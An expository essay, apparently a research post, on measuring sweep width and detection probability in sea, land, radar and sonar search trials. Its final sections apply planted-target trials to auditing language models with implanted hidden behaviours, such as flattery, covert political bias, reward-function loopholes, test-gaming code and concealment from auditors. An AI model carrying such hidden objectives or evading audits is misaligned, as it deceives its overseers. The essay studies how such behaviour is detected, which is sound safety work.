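Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test, but a direct calculation also shows no significant difference between the helicopters. For the raft in excellent conditions, the difference is 0.48 miles, with a standard error of roughly 0.5. The twenty results are not independent evidence for the HH-65A, because they all come from one fitted equation. The HH-65A's sweep width could still be a quarter larger in good conditions, and these data would not settle it, but that uncertainty is tolerable for choosing a table.

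Gross and colleagues found no difference between the helicopters, so they pooled the data from them. They also pooled the target types, assuming that waves, cloud and whitecaps have the same effect in the equation whether the target is a raft or a mannequin. Pooling gave them far more data on each condition and helped separate the effects of conditions that happened to occur together in one trial. If the windiest night of a trial happens to have a full moon, an analyst with only that trial might conclude that wind makes targets easier to detect.

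The pooled equation could still be wrong for particular targets, so the researchers tested it on small batches of data, each with one type of target in either good or poor conditions. For rafts and mannequins, the batches gave eight sweep widths to compare with the pooled ones. Six fell within the pooled equation's 68% intervals, about as many as expected. The other two were both for rafts in poor conditions, where the pooled equation gave lower values than the batches (0.51 miles against 0.63 for rafts without lights, and 0.72 against 0.87 for rafts with lights). The pooled equation had already been fitted to these batches, so this test was weaker than leaving a batch out, fitting the equation to the rest and then predicting the omitted batch.

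### Searchers on foot

The land trials of Koester and colleagues produced an even wider range of sweep widths. In a Virginia hardwood forest in winter, the sweep width for an adult-sized figure in a high-visibility colour was 142 metres. In dense forest in Washington State, it was 17 metres for a figure in a low-visibility colour. For hats and other small, bright clues, it ranged from 8 metres in Washington to 20 metres in California.

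In Robe and Frost's example, three searchers walk a total of 7.5 km in a segment of 1.5 square kilometres. Their POD would be 51% with a sweep width of 142 metres and 8% with a sweep width of 17 metres.

Koester and colleagues calculated these values with the crossing-point method, which takes half the sweep width (W) to be the distance from the track at which the number of misses closer in equals the number of hits farther out. In their example, 32 searchers each passed 12 orange gloves, which made 384 opportunities, with 179 hits and 205 misses. The analyst adds up the misses outwards from the track and the hits inwards from the farthest glove, and draws both running totals on one graph. The lines cross at about 18 metres, so W is 36 metres.

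The crossing-point method is not very sensitive to odd results. Searchers found the glove at 41 metres 25 times out of 32, although none of them found the one at 31 metres and only two found the one at 32 metres. That one visible glove would add a lot of area to the far end of a lateral range curve drawn straight through the points. In the crossing-point method, it adds 25 hits to a running total and moves the crossing much less. Koester and colleagues think the method is probably more accurate than measuring the area when data are scarce. But it depends on the targets being spread evenly over distance, and a dozen randomly placed targets may not be spread evenly.

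The trials also recorded details about the searchers, who on average had 8.7 years in search and rescue and had been on 47 searches. More experienced people did not find more targets. Sex made no difference, nor did speed between 1 and 3 km/h. Detection rose with age up to about 40 and then declined. Park rangers and people trained in tracking seemed to do better. Koester and colleagues report "dramatic" effects of height, colour-blindness, morale and fatigue.

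The evidence for these dramatic effects is weak. Koester and colleagues call their look at such factors cursory and say the trials weren't meant to measure them. When analysts look at nine or more characteristics, chance can easily make one or two seem important. Colour-blindness affects about one man in twelve, so a trial with thirty searchers would include only two or three colour-blind people. Searchers rated their own fatigue and morale, and tired people may also have walked later in the day, when the light was different. The trials didn't record light levels, though Koester and colleagues want future ones to. The effect of fatigue is the most believable of the four, since lookouts at sea also got worse with time. The finding on experience needs care too, because such an experienced group may have included few real beginners.

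Koester and colleagues also asked whether searchers could judge their own POD. If they could, planners could ask them instead of running trials. The researchers plotted the POD each searcher predicted against the share of targets that searcher found. They concluded, in line with earlier research, that searchers are unlikely to predict their POD correctly.

Some mismatch would appear even if people knew their own abilities perfectly. A searcher with a true POD of 50% who passes 12 targets will usually find between 3 and 9 of them, for a measured POD of 25% to 75%. One walk is therefore too short to show that a particular person judges badly. Planners can rely on a team's own estimate only if predictions are not too high on average and people who predict more also find more. A comparison over many searchers can test both conditions.

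### Values for places nobody has tested

Planners of searches at sea mostly get sweep width from tables. The *International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual* gives a basic sweep width for each type of target, which the planner multiplies by correction factors for weather, crew fatigue and aircraft speed. This method is quick and needs no computer, but it assumes that each factor has the same proportional effect whatever the other conditions are.

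In the results of Edwards and colleagues, the cutters' sweep widths were 20 to 45% larger than the rescue boats' in excellent conditions and 55 to 120% larger in fair conditions, so any single factor for the type of craft would be wrong in at least one of them. Part of this pattern comes from the logistic equation, in which a worse lookout position lowers the probability of detection only slightly when detection is almost certain but a lot when it is doubtful. That is probably true of real lookouts as well.

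An equation can be just as misleading as a table outside the conditions that produced it. Gross and colleagues warn against using a trial with winds of 2 to 18 knots to predict sweep width at 30 knots. Edwards and colleagues did give a sweep width at 30 knots for aircraft searching for canopied rafts, 0.2 ± 0.5 nautical miles. Their data for such winds came from the 12 opportunities off Florida. The interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a width. Gross and colleagues later avoided this problem by using asymmetric intervals that can't go below zero.

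Land planners have a harder problem, since vegetation varies so much from place to place. Koester and colleagues count 52 ecological provinces in the United States, and nobody is likely to run trials in all of them for every kind of target and season. The correlation that Chiacchia and colleagues found offers a shortcut:

W ≈ 1.645 × Rd

where Rd is the average distance at which a target comes into view. It is almost interchangeable with the average maximum detection range (AMDR), with an R² of 0.997 between them.

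| Target's visibility | Fitted ratio of W to Rd | R² | Ratio recommended to planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.773 | 0.867 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 1.556 | 0.560 | 1.6 |
| Low | 1.135 | 0.319 | 1.1 |

If searchers found every target within Rd and none beyond it, the ratio of sweep width to Rd would be 2. The ratio is close to that for bright targets, at 1.8, but only 1.1 for dull ones, because searchers miss many of them even at short range. For a target that comes into view at 50 metres (its Rd), a planner would use a sweep width of 90 metres if it is bright and 55 metres if it is dull.

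Rd accounted for a share of 0.827 of the variation in W (the R²) for all the targets together, but a planner can't use R² as the error on an estimate. If R² has its usual meaning here, the typical remaining error is √(1 − R²) times the original spread of sweep widths. That is about 42% of the spread for all targets together and 83% for low-visibility ones, so for a person in dull clothing, measuring Rd removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty in sweep width. The three ratios are also less distinct than they appear in the table, because only the high and low classes differed significantly. Chiacchia and colleagues call for more trials with medium- and low-visibility targets, and in dry country.

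The shortcut is still much better than a guess, especially for bright targets. *Determining Probabilistic Spatial Patterns of Lost Persons and their Detection Characteristics* (Koester, 2018) includes it among simple rules of thumb for land searchers, along with corrections for darkness, fatigue, training and torch brightness.

### How trials differ from real searches

In a trial, searchers know there is something to find. On a real search, the missing person may well be in another team's segment. Trials also offer far more targets per hour, and each find probably helps keep a searcher alert. Both differences should make measured sweep widths too large. Keeping the number of targets secret limits the effect but can't remove it. Gross and colleagues' crews also had the help of knowing each night which type of target was out. A crew looking for a known raft would have the same help, but a crew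 that doesn't know what is left of a missing boat would not.

Targets can also differ from the real thing in ways that change the sweep width. Gross and colleagues' mannequins wore lifejackets with reflective tape. On a moonless night in otherwise good conditions, switching on the helicopter's landing lights raised the mannequins' sweep width from 0.11 to 0.72 nautical miles. Gross and colleagues doubt that the lights would help nearly as much with a person who had no tape. A planner who used the higher figure for someone in a dark jacket could overestimate the sweep width several times over.

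Searchers are more alert in a trial than on a real search, which pushes the estimate of sweep width up. Trial targets can't wave or shout, which pushes the estimate down for people who can respond, and people usually defend trials as conservative for this reason. We can't assume that the two errors cancel, and when the missing person is unconscious, only the first applies, so the estimate has no safety margin. For people who can respond, Koester and others have adapted the method, in trials where searchers blow whistles and listen for an answering shout.

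Edwards and colleagues had no trials in bad weather, so they compared the conditions they did have with those in the Coast Guard's 1979 rescue cases involving targets of about the same size. In the trials where surface craft searched for boats, the ranges of wind, swell and visibility covered 98%, 93% and 91% of those cases, respectively. Most rescues therefore take place in weather that trials can include, but the rest are probably among the most dangerous for the people in the water.

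Bad weather also makes it harder to turn a sweep width into a POD. With winds of at least 15 knots and swells of at least 3 feet, surface crews found 19 of the 46 boats they passed within a mile, and only 1 of the 41 farther out. When searchers can see such a short distance to either side, straying from the planned lines leaves strips of water unsearched, and a POD calculated for evenly spaced tracks will be too high even if the sweep width is right.

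Averaging sweep width over different conditions within one search area can hide even more. Suppose half of Robe and Frost's segment is open winter woodland with a sweep width of 142 metres, and the other half is dense forest with a sweep width of 17 metres. If the team spreads its effort evenly, its POD is 51% in the woodland and 8% in the forest, or about 30% overall. A planner who used the average sweep width of 79.5 metres would get 33%, which is close to the overall POD, but would also apply that 33% to the forest, where the POD is only 8%. The planner might then send the next team somewhere else.

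## Naval and instrument trials: radar, sonar and mine hunting

In some of the Block Island Sound trials, Coast Guard aircraft also searched for the planted boats and rafts with side-looking radar, which sends microwave pulses sideways and builds a picture of the sea from the echoes. *Utilization of AN/APS-94 Side-Looking Airborne Radar Systems in Search and Rescue* (Osmer, Nash and colleagues, 1982) reports results for two versions, an operational one that the Coast Guard used for oil spills and a prototype with a more sophisticated image processor.

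Unlike a lookout's lateral range curve, which is usually highest near the track, the radar's is zero there because its pulses leave the aircraft at an angle and miss a strip directly below. The strip extends to each side by about the aircraft's altitude, so at 3,000 feet it is about one nautical mile wide. Beyond the strip, the radar detected Coast Guard vessels of 41 to 95 feet nearly every time, out to about two thirds of its maximum range. For small boats and rafts, the curve rises to a single peak away from the track and then falls.

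The table gives half sweep widths in nautical miles, with 90% confidence limits. A half sweep width is the area under the curve on one side of the aircraft.

| Target | Operational radar | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard vessel, 41–95 feet | 23.6 (22.0–24.9) | 40.8 (38.5–42.6) |
| Small boat with engine and equipment, 16–21 feet | 10.4 (8.6–12.3) | 16.9 (15.7–18.2) |
| Bare fibreglass boat, 13–18 feet | 8.0 (6.5–9.6) | 10.6 (9.7–11.5) |
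| Canopied raft for 4–6 people | 6.3 (5.2–7.6) | 9.0 (8.1–10.1) |

The Coast Guard's earlier report on these trials labelled the same numbers "sweep widths" in two tables. A planner who trusted the label would have used half the true sweep width. This error would have been on the safe side, because it would have made PODs too low.

The operational radar's full sweep width for a canopied raft is 12.6 nautical miles, about twice what lookouts on a cutter achieved in the calmest conditions. The comparison favors the radar, however, because analysts examined the film and videotape after each flight, knowing where the targets were. Someone who knows where to look can pick out a faint spot that an operator watching a live screen would miss. Osmer and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound and advise caution in using them to predict a real search.

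### Filling the blind strip

Lookouts do best close to the track, where the radar detects nothing, so Osmer and colleagues recommend using both. They would have the lookouts concentrate on the water directly ahead and on a band to each side slightly wider than the aircraft's height. If the radar and the lookouts miss targets independently, the combined curve is

p(x) = 1 − (1 − p_radar(x)) × (1 − p_visual(x))

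The lookouts can't help at night or in fog, so the crew has to fly a second radar search with the tracks shifted sideways to cover the blind strips of the first.

Sweep width alone isn't enough to set the track spacing for this radar, so Osmer and colleagues work from the shape of the curve. The operational radar reaches 27 nautical miles, and for large vessels they put the tracks 45 miles apart. The weak outer thirds of the curves from neighboring tracks then overlap, and the POD in good weather is close to 100%. For rafts and small boats they recommend 20 miles. At that spacing, the chance of detecting a raft between the tracks varies from 56% to 77%, except in the blind strips.

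The size and material of the target affected detection far more than anything else. Swell, wind, rain and humidity also reduced detection of small targets, though some of these effects were significant only for one version of the radar. Radar detects targets regardless of colour, but this also means that its operator can't rule out a white yacht when searching for an orange raft, as a lookout can. Osmer and colleagues advise using the radar mainly where there is little other traffic.

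### Width and probability in mine hunting

A minehunter searches the seabed with sonar, identifies whatever looks like a mine, and destroys the mines. Navies test the sonar by sailing the minehunter past dummy mines at known positions. *New Methods to Evaluate the Detection Performance of a Minehunter* (Cao and Bell, 1999) describes two kinds of trial that Australia's navy uses.

One type of trial measures how far ahead of the ship the sonar detects a mine, which matters because the ship has to stop in time. It usually takes 25 to 30 runs. An earlier Australian procedure counted every miss as a range of zero. In one of Cao and Bell's data sets, the sonar detected the mine on 17 of 24 runs, always between 705 and 793 metres. With the seven zeros included, the average range is 526 metres, where the sonar never detected the mine. Cao and Bell instead describe the ranges of the detections alone,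 then multiply the resulting curve by the share of runs with a detection, here 71%.

The other kind of trial measures how detection falls off to the sides, which is the lateral range curve under another name. Naval planners often approximate this curve with a rectangle or trapezoid, described by two numbers from a NATO manual. The characteristic probability, B, is the height of the shape. The characteristic width, A, is the width of the rectangle, or the width of the trapezoid halfway up. The area of either shape is A × B, which serves as the sweep width, W.

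Keeping A and B separate preserves some of the curve's shape, which affects the POD on parallel tracks. On tracks 200 metres apart, a sonar with A = 200 metres and B = 0.9 detects 90% of the mines. A sonar with A = 400 metres and B = 0.45 has the same product, 180 metres, but detects only about 70% if its two chances to detect each mine are independent.

Cao and Bell work through a width trial in which the contract required A = 200 metres and B = 0.9. The ship had 184 encounters with mines and detected 74.

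| Distance to the side (m) | Encounters | Hits | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 and beyond | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| −150 | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| −100 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| −50 | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| 0 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| 50 | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 100 | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| 150 | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| 200 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 250 and beyond | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The analysts fitted a bell-shaped curve centred on the ship's track and found that the area under it was 177.6 metres. The contract required at least 180 metres, so they concluded that the sonar had failed.

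The data don't support such a firm verdict. Each row between −150 and 200 stands for a band 50 metres wide. Adding up the share detected in each band and multiplying by 50 gives an area of about 190 metres, which would be a pass. The standard error, calculated from the number of encounters in each band, is about 14 metres. This trial is much too small to detect a shortfall of 2.4 metres, and settling it would take thousands more encounters. Cao and Bell calculate the uncertainty in each band but leave open how to use it in the verdict.

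The table also shows lopsided detection, which had dropped to 26% on one side of the ship at a distance where it was still above 80% on the other. Cao and Bell treat a small sideways shift as random error and advise investigating a large one. The cause could be a sonar that was weaker on one side, or an error in the recorded positions of the mines or the ship. Sailing past the same mines in the opposite direction would help distinguish these, because the sonar's weaker side would turn with the ship.

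### What navies keep secret

The definitions of A and B are public, but the values for real sonars against real mines generally aren't. The NATO manual that defines them was classified confidential. *Evaluation of mine threat* (Redmayne, 1996), an unclassified NATO report, cites the same manual and assumes A = 200 metres and B = 0.9 for minesweeping, which sets mines off instead of finding them. Cao and Bell's example uses the same figures, so they are probably a conventional illustration rather than the measured performance of any particular system.

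NATO has traditionally measured success in mine hunting by percentage clearance, the average probability of clearing a mine over the whole minefield. Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors (2021), in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, object that this average can hide large local variation, as an average sweep width does when half of a search segment is dense forest. They divide the minefield into cells of 2 by 2 metres, or 500,000 cells for an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. For each cell they use the probability that the search detects a mine and correctly classes it as mine-like, and the probability of a false alarm.

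The software estimates the two probabilities for each of the half a million cells without a dummy mine planted in every one. It measures features of the sonar image around a cell, such as how cluttered the seabed looks, and converts them into the probabilities with a formula that researchers have fitted to real or simulated sonar data. This lets the estimate follow changes in the seabed during a mission. Its accuracy depends on whether the fitting data included seabeds and mines like those in the search.

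With robot minehunters, planners have also returned to the old mistake of planning by maximum range. *MCM planning and evaluation for a UxV Toolbox* (Brothers, 2019), a paper from a manufacturer of such systems, reports that planners generally space the tracks by the default width of the sonar image. But the sonar may reliably classify a small object only over a narrower band.

### Planting objects that should be rejected

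In the summer of 1995, the U.S. Navy built a test range off Kauai, Hawaii, for equipment that finds old bombs and shells underwater. *Classification and Mapping of Underwater Unexploded Ordnance (UXO)* (Wicklund, Black and colleagues, 1997) describes how the Navy placed 257 pieces of inert ordnance, from groups of rifle-calibre cartridges to large aircraft bombs, on and under the seabed in water 1 to 50 metres deep. The Navy also placed 41 man-made objects that were not ordnance, as false targets.

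Without the false targets, a team could have scored perfectly by reporting every object on the seabed as ordnance. Wicklund and colleagues therefore calculated separate detection ratios for ordnance and for other objects. They also scored misidentifications of ordnance as harmless and of harmless objects as ordnance, and calculated a separate false-alarm rate.

A University of Hawaii team tried out the range using methods it had developed to find mineral deposits. It practised in a calibration area and then searched a separate demonstration area. Wicklund and colleagues had to decide how close a reported position must be to a planted object to count as a detection. With a limit of 31 metres, the team located 17 targets. 17 out of 257 isn't a detection rate, because the 257 pieces include those in the calibration area and the sensors covered only part of the range.

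A limit of 31 metres is also generous. Circles of that radius around all 298 planted objects could cover up to 17% of the range, so if the objects were spread evenly, about one in six marks placed on the map at random would count as detections. Wicklund and colleagues therefore compared the team's score with random guessing. Because the team had trouble with navigation, the researchers also used the known target positions to correct it and scored the team again. This can show how much of the error came from navigation, but no one could make the same correction on a real clearance.

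Later equipment made such a wide limit unnecessary. Carroll (2009), in *Underwater (UW) Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Multi-Sensor Data Base (MSDB) Collection*, reports that in 2008 trials a sonar detected every planted target and mapped it to within 25 centimetres of its true position. A circle of that radius has about one fifteen-thousandth the area of a 31-metre one, so chance matches would add little to the detection rate. Even with a 100% detection rate, we cannot judge how useful the sonar would be without knowing its false-alarm rate.

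Planted false targets only partly show how often a team mistakes other objects for ordnance. With 41 of them, the standard error on the share wrongly called ordnance can be as high as 8 percentage points. That share also depends on what the organisers plant, since a steel pipe resembles a shell much more closely than a car tyre does. The seabed also has its own rocks and rubbish. If a team reports something where the organisers planted nothing, it may have found a real object that they didn't know about.

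### Why the alarm threshold has to come first

Most detection instruments produce a continuous signal, such as the brightness of an echo, and someone has to decide how strong it must be to count as an alarm. Lowering this threshold raises both the sweep width W and the number of false alarms, as happens when a searcher calls out at every odd-looking stump.

Suppose a minehunting sonar has two settings. The ship moves at 5 km/h, and each false alarm takes ten minutes to check.

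| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected within 100 m of the track | 60% | 90% |
| Mines detected from 100 to 150 m | 0% | 30% |
| Sweep width | 120 m | 210 m |
| False alarms per km of track | 2 | 15 |
| Time per km, with checking | 32 minutes | 162 minutes |
| Area effectively swept per hour | 0.23 km² | 0.08 km² |

Against the same mines on the same seabed, the sonar has a sweep width of 120 or 210 metres, depending on the detection threshold. A manufacturer could truthfully quote the larger figure and leave out the fifteen false alarms. A trial therefore has to fix the threshold before it starts and report the false-alarm rate along with W.

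The setting with the larger sweep width isn't always more useful. When the crew has to check every alarm, the strict setting effectively sweeps almost three times as much area per hour as the loose one. The loose setting may be better if the crew only needs to find a safe route and can steer around every alarm. It may also be better if some mines are half buried and always return a faint echo, because the strict setting would miss them on every pass.

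If a trial records the strength of every signal, analysts can apply different thresholds afterwards and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off between the two rates. *Combining model based and in situ performance prediction to evaluate detection*, by Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack, describes a sonar model that produces ROC curves as well as the probability of detection and classification at each range.

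The radar trials left this trade-off partly unexplored. Osmer and colleagues found that more amplification than the prototype's operators normally used might improve the detection of small targets. It would also tend to strengthen the echoes from waves. Since the analysts already knew where the targets were, a planner can't use their sweep widths to estimate how many false alarms an operator would have had at the higher setting.

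### Targets that give a signal only now and then

A submarine's periscope breaks the surface only briefly, so an observer can detect it only if it appears while the submarine is within range. Brintzenhofe, in *Deriving Effective Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals*, works out how this affects sweep width, W. The same difficulty would arise with an AI model that shows a hidden behaviour only in some contexts.

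Suppose a sensor detects any signal given within a distance R, and the target passes in a straight line at a relative speed v. If its lateral range is x, it spends a distance of 2√(R² − x²) inside the circle of radius R around the sensor. Dividing by v gives the time it spends there. If signals come at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during that time is

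p(x) = 1 − exp(−(2λ / v) × √(R² − x²)), for x between −R and R

W is the area under this curve, as before. If signals are frequent or the target passes slowly, W approaches 2R. If signals are rare, W is close to λπR² / v. In that case, doubling the range makes W about four times as large, because the target can be detected farther out and stays within range for longer.

Brintzenhofe's example is a rowboat drifting down a channel at night at 4 knots, past an observer with an infrared sensor. A faint lamp on the boat's stern is detectable at 1.5 nautical miles. The man in the boat lights a cigarette about once an hour, and the flare is detectable at 3 nautical miles. The sweep width is 3 nautical miles with the lamp alone and 5.36 with the cigarettes as well. In a channel 20 nautical miles wide, with two observers far enough apart that their coverage doesn't overlap, the cigarettes raise the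 chance of detecting the boat from 30% to about 54%.

The 5.36 figure assumes that he smokes at fairly regular intervals. If he lit cigarettes at random times, still once an hour on average, the formula would give a sweep width of about 4.7 nautical miles. Random timing leaves some long gaps in which the boat can pass, and puts other cigarettes so close together that the extra ones are wasted.

Without the lamp, and with random timing, the sweep width is about 4.0 nautical miles at 4 knots and 2.6 at 8 knots. For an intermittent target, experimenters need to record how often the signal occurs and how long the searcher stays within range, because sweep width depends on speed and signal rate.

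## What could stand for region, target and distance in a neural network

To run a planted-target trial on an AI model, an experimenter has to define the searcher, the target, the region and the distance between searcher and target. Nobody seems to have applied sweep width to interpretability methods, so the definitions below are a new, untested proposal.

The nearest published idea comes from *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical paper about auditing classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It treats an audit as a search through the set of all classifiers that the one under audit might be. Each answer to a query rules some of them out, and the auditor always picks the query that is guaranteed to rule out the most. The auditor can stop once the remaining classifiers are enough to settle the audit's question, without identifying the exact one. This auditor never overlooks anything,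 whereas a real auditor might have the evidence of a hidden goal on the screen and not notice it. Only a trial can show how often that happens.

### Terms that carry over

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built something close to a planted-target trial in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions. An auditor, itself a language model, investigated one of these models until the auditor had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

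| In a search trial | In an audit trial |
|---|---|
| Searcher or sensor | An interpretability method, together with the person or program using it |
| Target | An implanted objective |
| Detection opportunity | One audit of one model that has an implant |
| Hit | The auditor names the implanted objective |
| False report | The auditor names something nobody implanted |
| Track | The prompts the auditor sends and the internal readings it takes, in order |
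| Effort | Tokens, tool calls or hours |
| Environment | The model around the implant: its size, its earlier training, its other quirks |
| Segment | Region |
| Lateral range | Nothing satisfactory |

The searcher has to include whoever uses the method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often didn't help the automated auditor. One tool let the auditor give the model raw text to continue, but the auditor never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A radar's sweep width depends on who is watching the screen, and similarly, a detection rate measured with one auditor may not hold for another using the same tool.

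The rule for scoring a hit works like an alarm threshold. If an auditor gets ten guesses at one implanted behaviour, most will usually be wrong, but allowing only one guess would lower the detection rate. False reports are also hard to score, because an auditor who names something nobody implanted may have found unwanted behaviour that the original model already had.

A trial that compares methods should measure effort by the computing time or money behind every tool, as well as by tokens. The limit of 25,000 tokens covers what the auditor writes but not what its tools produce. One tool gave the auditor summaries of 50 conversations, which the researchers had picked from the results of running another auditing program on the model with 106 different starting instructions. That work was done before the count began, so a detection rate per token would make this tool look more efficient than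 it is.

### Candidates for region

A segment of woodland makes a good region because organisers can put a target in it, planners can send a team to it, and searching is about equally hard throughout. A region of a model should have the same three properties.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, changes them and passes them on. Llama 3.3 70B, which Sheshadri and colleagues used for their main results, has 80 layers. A region could be a group of layers, part of the space of possible activations, a family of contexts in which someone might use the model, or a class of implants.

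| Candidate | Can an experimenter place a target there? | Can an auditor direct effort there? | Is detection about equally hard throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers or components | Partly, because the effects spread to later layers | Yes, with tools that read or alter activations | Unknown |
| Parts of activation space | Possibly, but this is hard to check | Yes, with the same tools | Unknown |
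| Families of input contexts | Yes | Yes, with any tool | Only if the family is narrow |
| Classes of objective | Yes | Partly, by testing for one kind at a time | Only if the class is narrow |
| Training history | Yes | No | More so than in a mixture of histories |

Layers could serve as regions, since an auditor can read one layer without reading the others, but it is hard to assign a target to a single layer. If an experimenter trained only the weights of layer 30, the implant would start in a known place but wouldn't stay there, because every later layer works on layer 30's output. Ordinary training usually changes many layers at once, so the target has no single position.

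Activation space is harder still to divide into regions. The activations for one token at one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Auditors often divide that space with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. An auditor could treat each group of features as a region and search the groups one by one. To plant a target in one group, an experimenter would have to train a behaviour that works through those features and then show that it doesn't also work through others. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also divide them differently, so a region defined with one may have no exact counterpart in the other.

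Families of contexts are more practical as regions. Experimenters already tie implanted behaviours to contexts. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues implanted is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Another is leaving ways to cheat in a reward function (a scoring rule for training other systems) when someone asks the model to write one. An auditor can direct effort to either context by choosing what to ask. This also holds for methods that read activations, because a model has activations only when it is processing text, and the auditor chooses the text. An experimenter can therefore compare interpretability methods with plain questioning in the same regions.

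Some behaviours in a broad family will be harder to detect than others. "Requests for code" would include the reward functions and a behaviour that appears only on impossible programming problems, where the model writes code that merely passes the tests. An auditor could ask for dozens of ordinary programs without triggering either. Difficulty would vary less within narrower families, but each would need its own implants.

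Contexts also overlap, unlike the segments of a map. A question about a bill on medical AI belongs to law, medicine and AI at once, so the experimenter has to write the rule for assigning prompts to families before the trial. A model that flatters everyone does so in every family, so an auditor can find the flattery from any of them, and implants like that need a separate detection rate. The segments of a map cover the whole search area, but no list of contexts is complete. A thorough search of every family on the list gives no evidence about a goal that appears only in other contexts.

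The class of objective and the training history fit better as types of target, like rafts and boats, because an auditor looking at one model can't direct effort at "models trained in a certain way". A trial still has to separate these types. Without any special tool, the automated auditor identified the models that put animal welfare first in 60 of 64 runs, but those that defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained in those behaviours and taught the models not to confess.

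### Candidates for distance

A substitute for lateral range would need two of its properties. First, lateral range depends only on the positions of the track and the target, so it can be measured whether or not the searcher finds the target. Second, equal intervals of lateral range cover equal areas of ground. If objects are spread evenly over the area, the strip from 20 to 30 metres from the track contains as many on average as the strip from 120 to 130 metres.

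One substitute for distance is the number of layers between the layer an auditor reads and the layer an experimenter changed. It has the first property if the experimenter changed only one layer, but detection would vary oddly with it. On a fixed text, the activations before the changed layer are identical to the original model's, so an auditor reading there can't detect anything, while every later layer may carry a trace. There is also no reason to think that the step from layer 31 to 32 matters as much as the step from 78 to 79. Nor do the counts carry over to other models. Ten layers are an eighth of Llama 3.3 70B but a quarter of Qwen 3 14B, in which Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the same behaviours.

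Another substitute is how much the auditor's prompts differ from the context that triggers the behaviour. This has the first property only if the auditor sticks to a list of prompts written in advance. An auditor who can choose freely will follow up a hint with prompts closer to the trigger, so the distance would depend partly on what the auditor had already detected. Searchers in land trials have to stay on the track for the same reason. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. For example, one of the implanted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. A prompt that names a different employer is almost identical but doesn't trigger the behaviour.

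The weakness of the behaviour is easier to measure. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour and recorded the share in which the behaviour appeared clearly. An experimenter can do this before any audit. But this share is a property of the target alone, like the colour of a raft, and doesn't depend on where the auditor looks.

All three measures can still help explain results. An analyst can plot hits and misses against any of them, or enter them in a logistic regression as the Coast Guard's analysts did with wind and cloud, but the area under the resulting curve isn't a sweep width.

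### Why the area under the curve means nothing without a natural scale

To compare two texts, programs often turn each into a vector of length one. Some then take the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and others take the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The two measures always put pairs of texts in the same order, because for vectors of length one

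cosine distance = (straight-line distance)² / 2

Suppose a trial measures how far each prompt is from an implant's trigger, and the angle between them is at most 90 degrees. The straight-line distance then runs from 0 to about 1.41, and the cosine distance from 0 to 1. Method A detects every implant within a straight-line distance of 0.4 and none beyond it. Method B detects a quarter of the implants at every distance.

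| | Area, using straight-line distance | Area, using cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Method B | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Method A has the larger "width" on one scale and method B on the other. Every hit and miss is the same in both columns. In general, if an analyst replaces a distance x with y = g(x), where g is any increasing function, the area under the curve becomes

∫ p(x) g′(x) dx

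so g′(x) decides how much the detections at each distance count. By choosing g, an analyst can make the area almost any size.

A search on land doesn't have this problem. Changing from metres to feet multiplies both W and the track length by 3.28 and the area searched by 3.28², so the coverage stays the same. Squaring the lateral range would change the coverage, but nobody has a reason to do that, because objects on the ground have a density per square metre, whereas hidden objectives have no such density per unit of cosine distance.

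Morse gives a simple recipe for measuring W that shows where the length comes from. The organisers scatter T targets evenly over a band of width D and send an observer down the middle. If the observer finds n of them, then

W = D × n / T

With 40 targets in a band 200 metres wide, an observer who finds 12 has a sweep width, W, of 60 metres. If the organisers spread the same 40 targets over a band twice as wide, the observer should find about 6, and W is still 60 metres. The trial produces only the share of targets found, n / T, and multiplying this share by the width of the band, D, gives W. A neural network has no D, so a trial there gives only the share found.

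If someone knew how real hidden objectives were spread over a scale of dissimilarity, they could weight the detection curve by that spread. The result would be the same on any scale, because the spread would change along with the scale, but it would be an average POD, not a width. *XAudit* also has to choose a measure for its set of possible classifiers. It counts them if the set is finite, and otherwise uses the volume of an ellipsoid that roughly encloses them. Rescaling the axes linearly doesn't change the percentage by which a query cuts the volume, but rescaling them nonlinearly can. This dependence on scale matters less in *XAudit*, because the auditor uses the volume only to choose the next query.

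### A detection rate needs no width

Planners don't need W for its own sake. They need the POD, and in the random search formula W appears only in combination with other quantities. A searcher who moves at speed v for a time t covers a track of length vt, so in an area A

POD = 1 − exp(−Wvt / A)

Wv / A is a detection rate, the chance of finding the target per hour of searching while it remains unfound. For the segment in the worked example from Robe and Frost, the rate is about 0.019 per hour for each searcher, which gives the POD of 25% after fifteen hours. An experimenter could get the same rate without using lateral range by hiding a dummy in the segment many times, sending out searchers for a total of fifteen hours each time, and finding that they detect it in a quarter of the trials.

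An experimenter can do this with a model. If auditors find a share f of the implants in a region after an effort E, the detection rate is

λ = −ln(1 − f) / E

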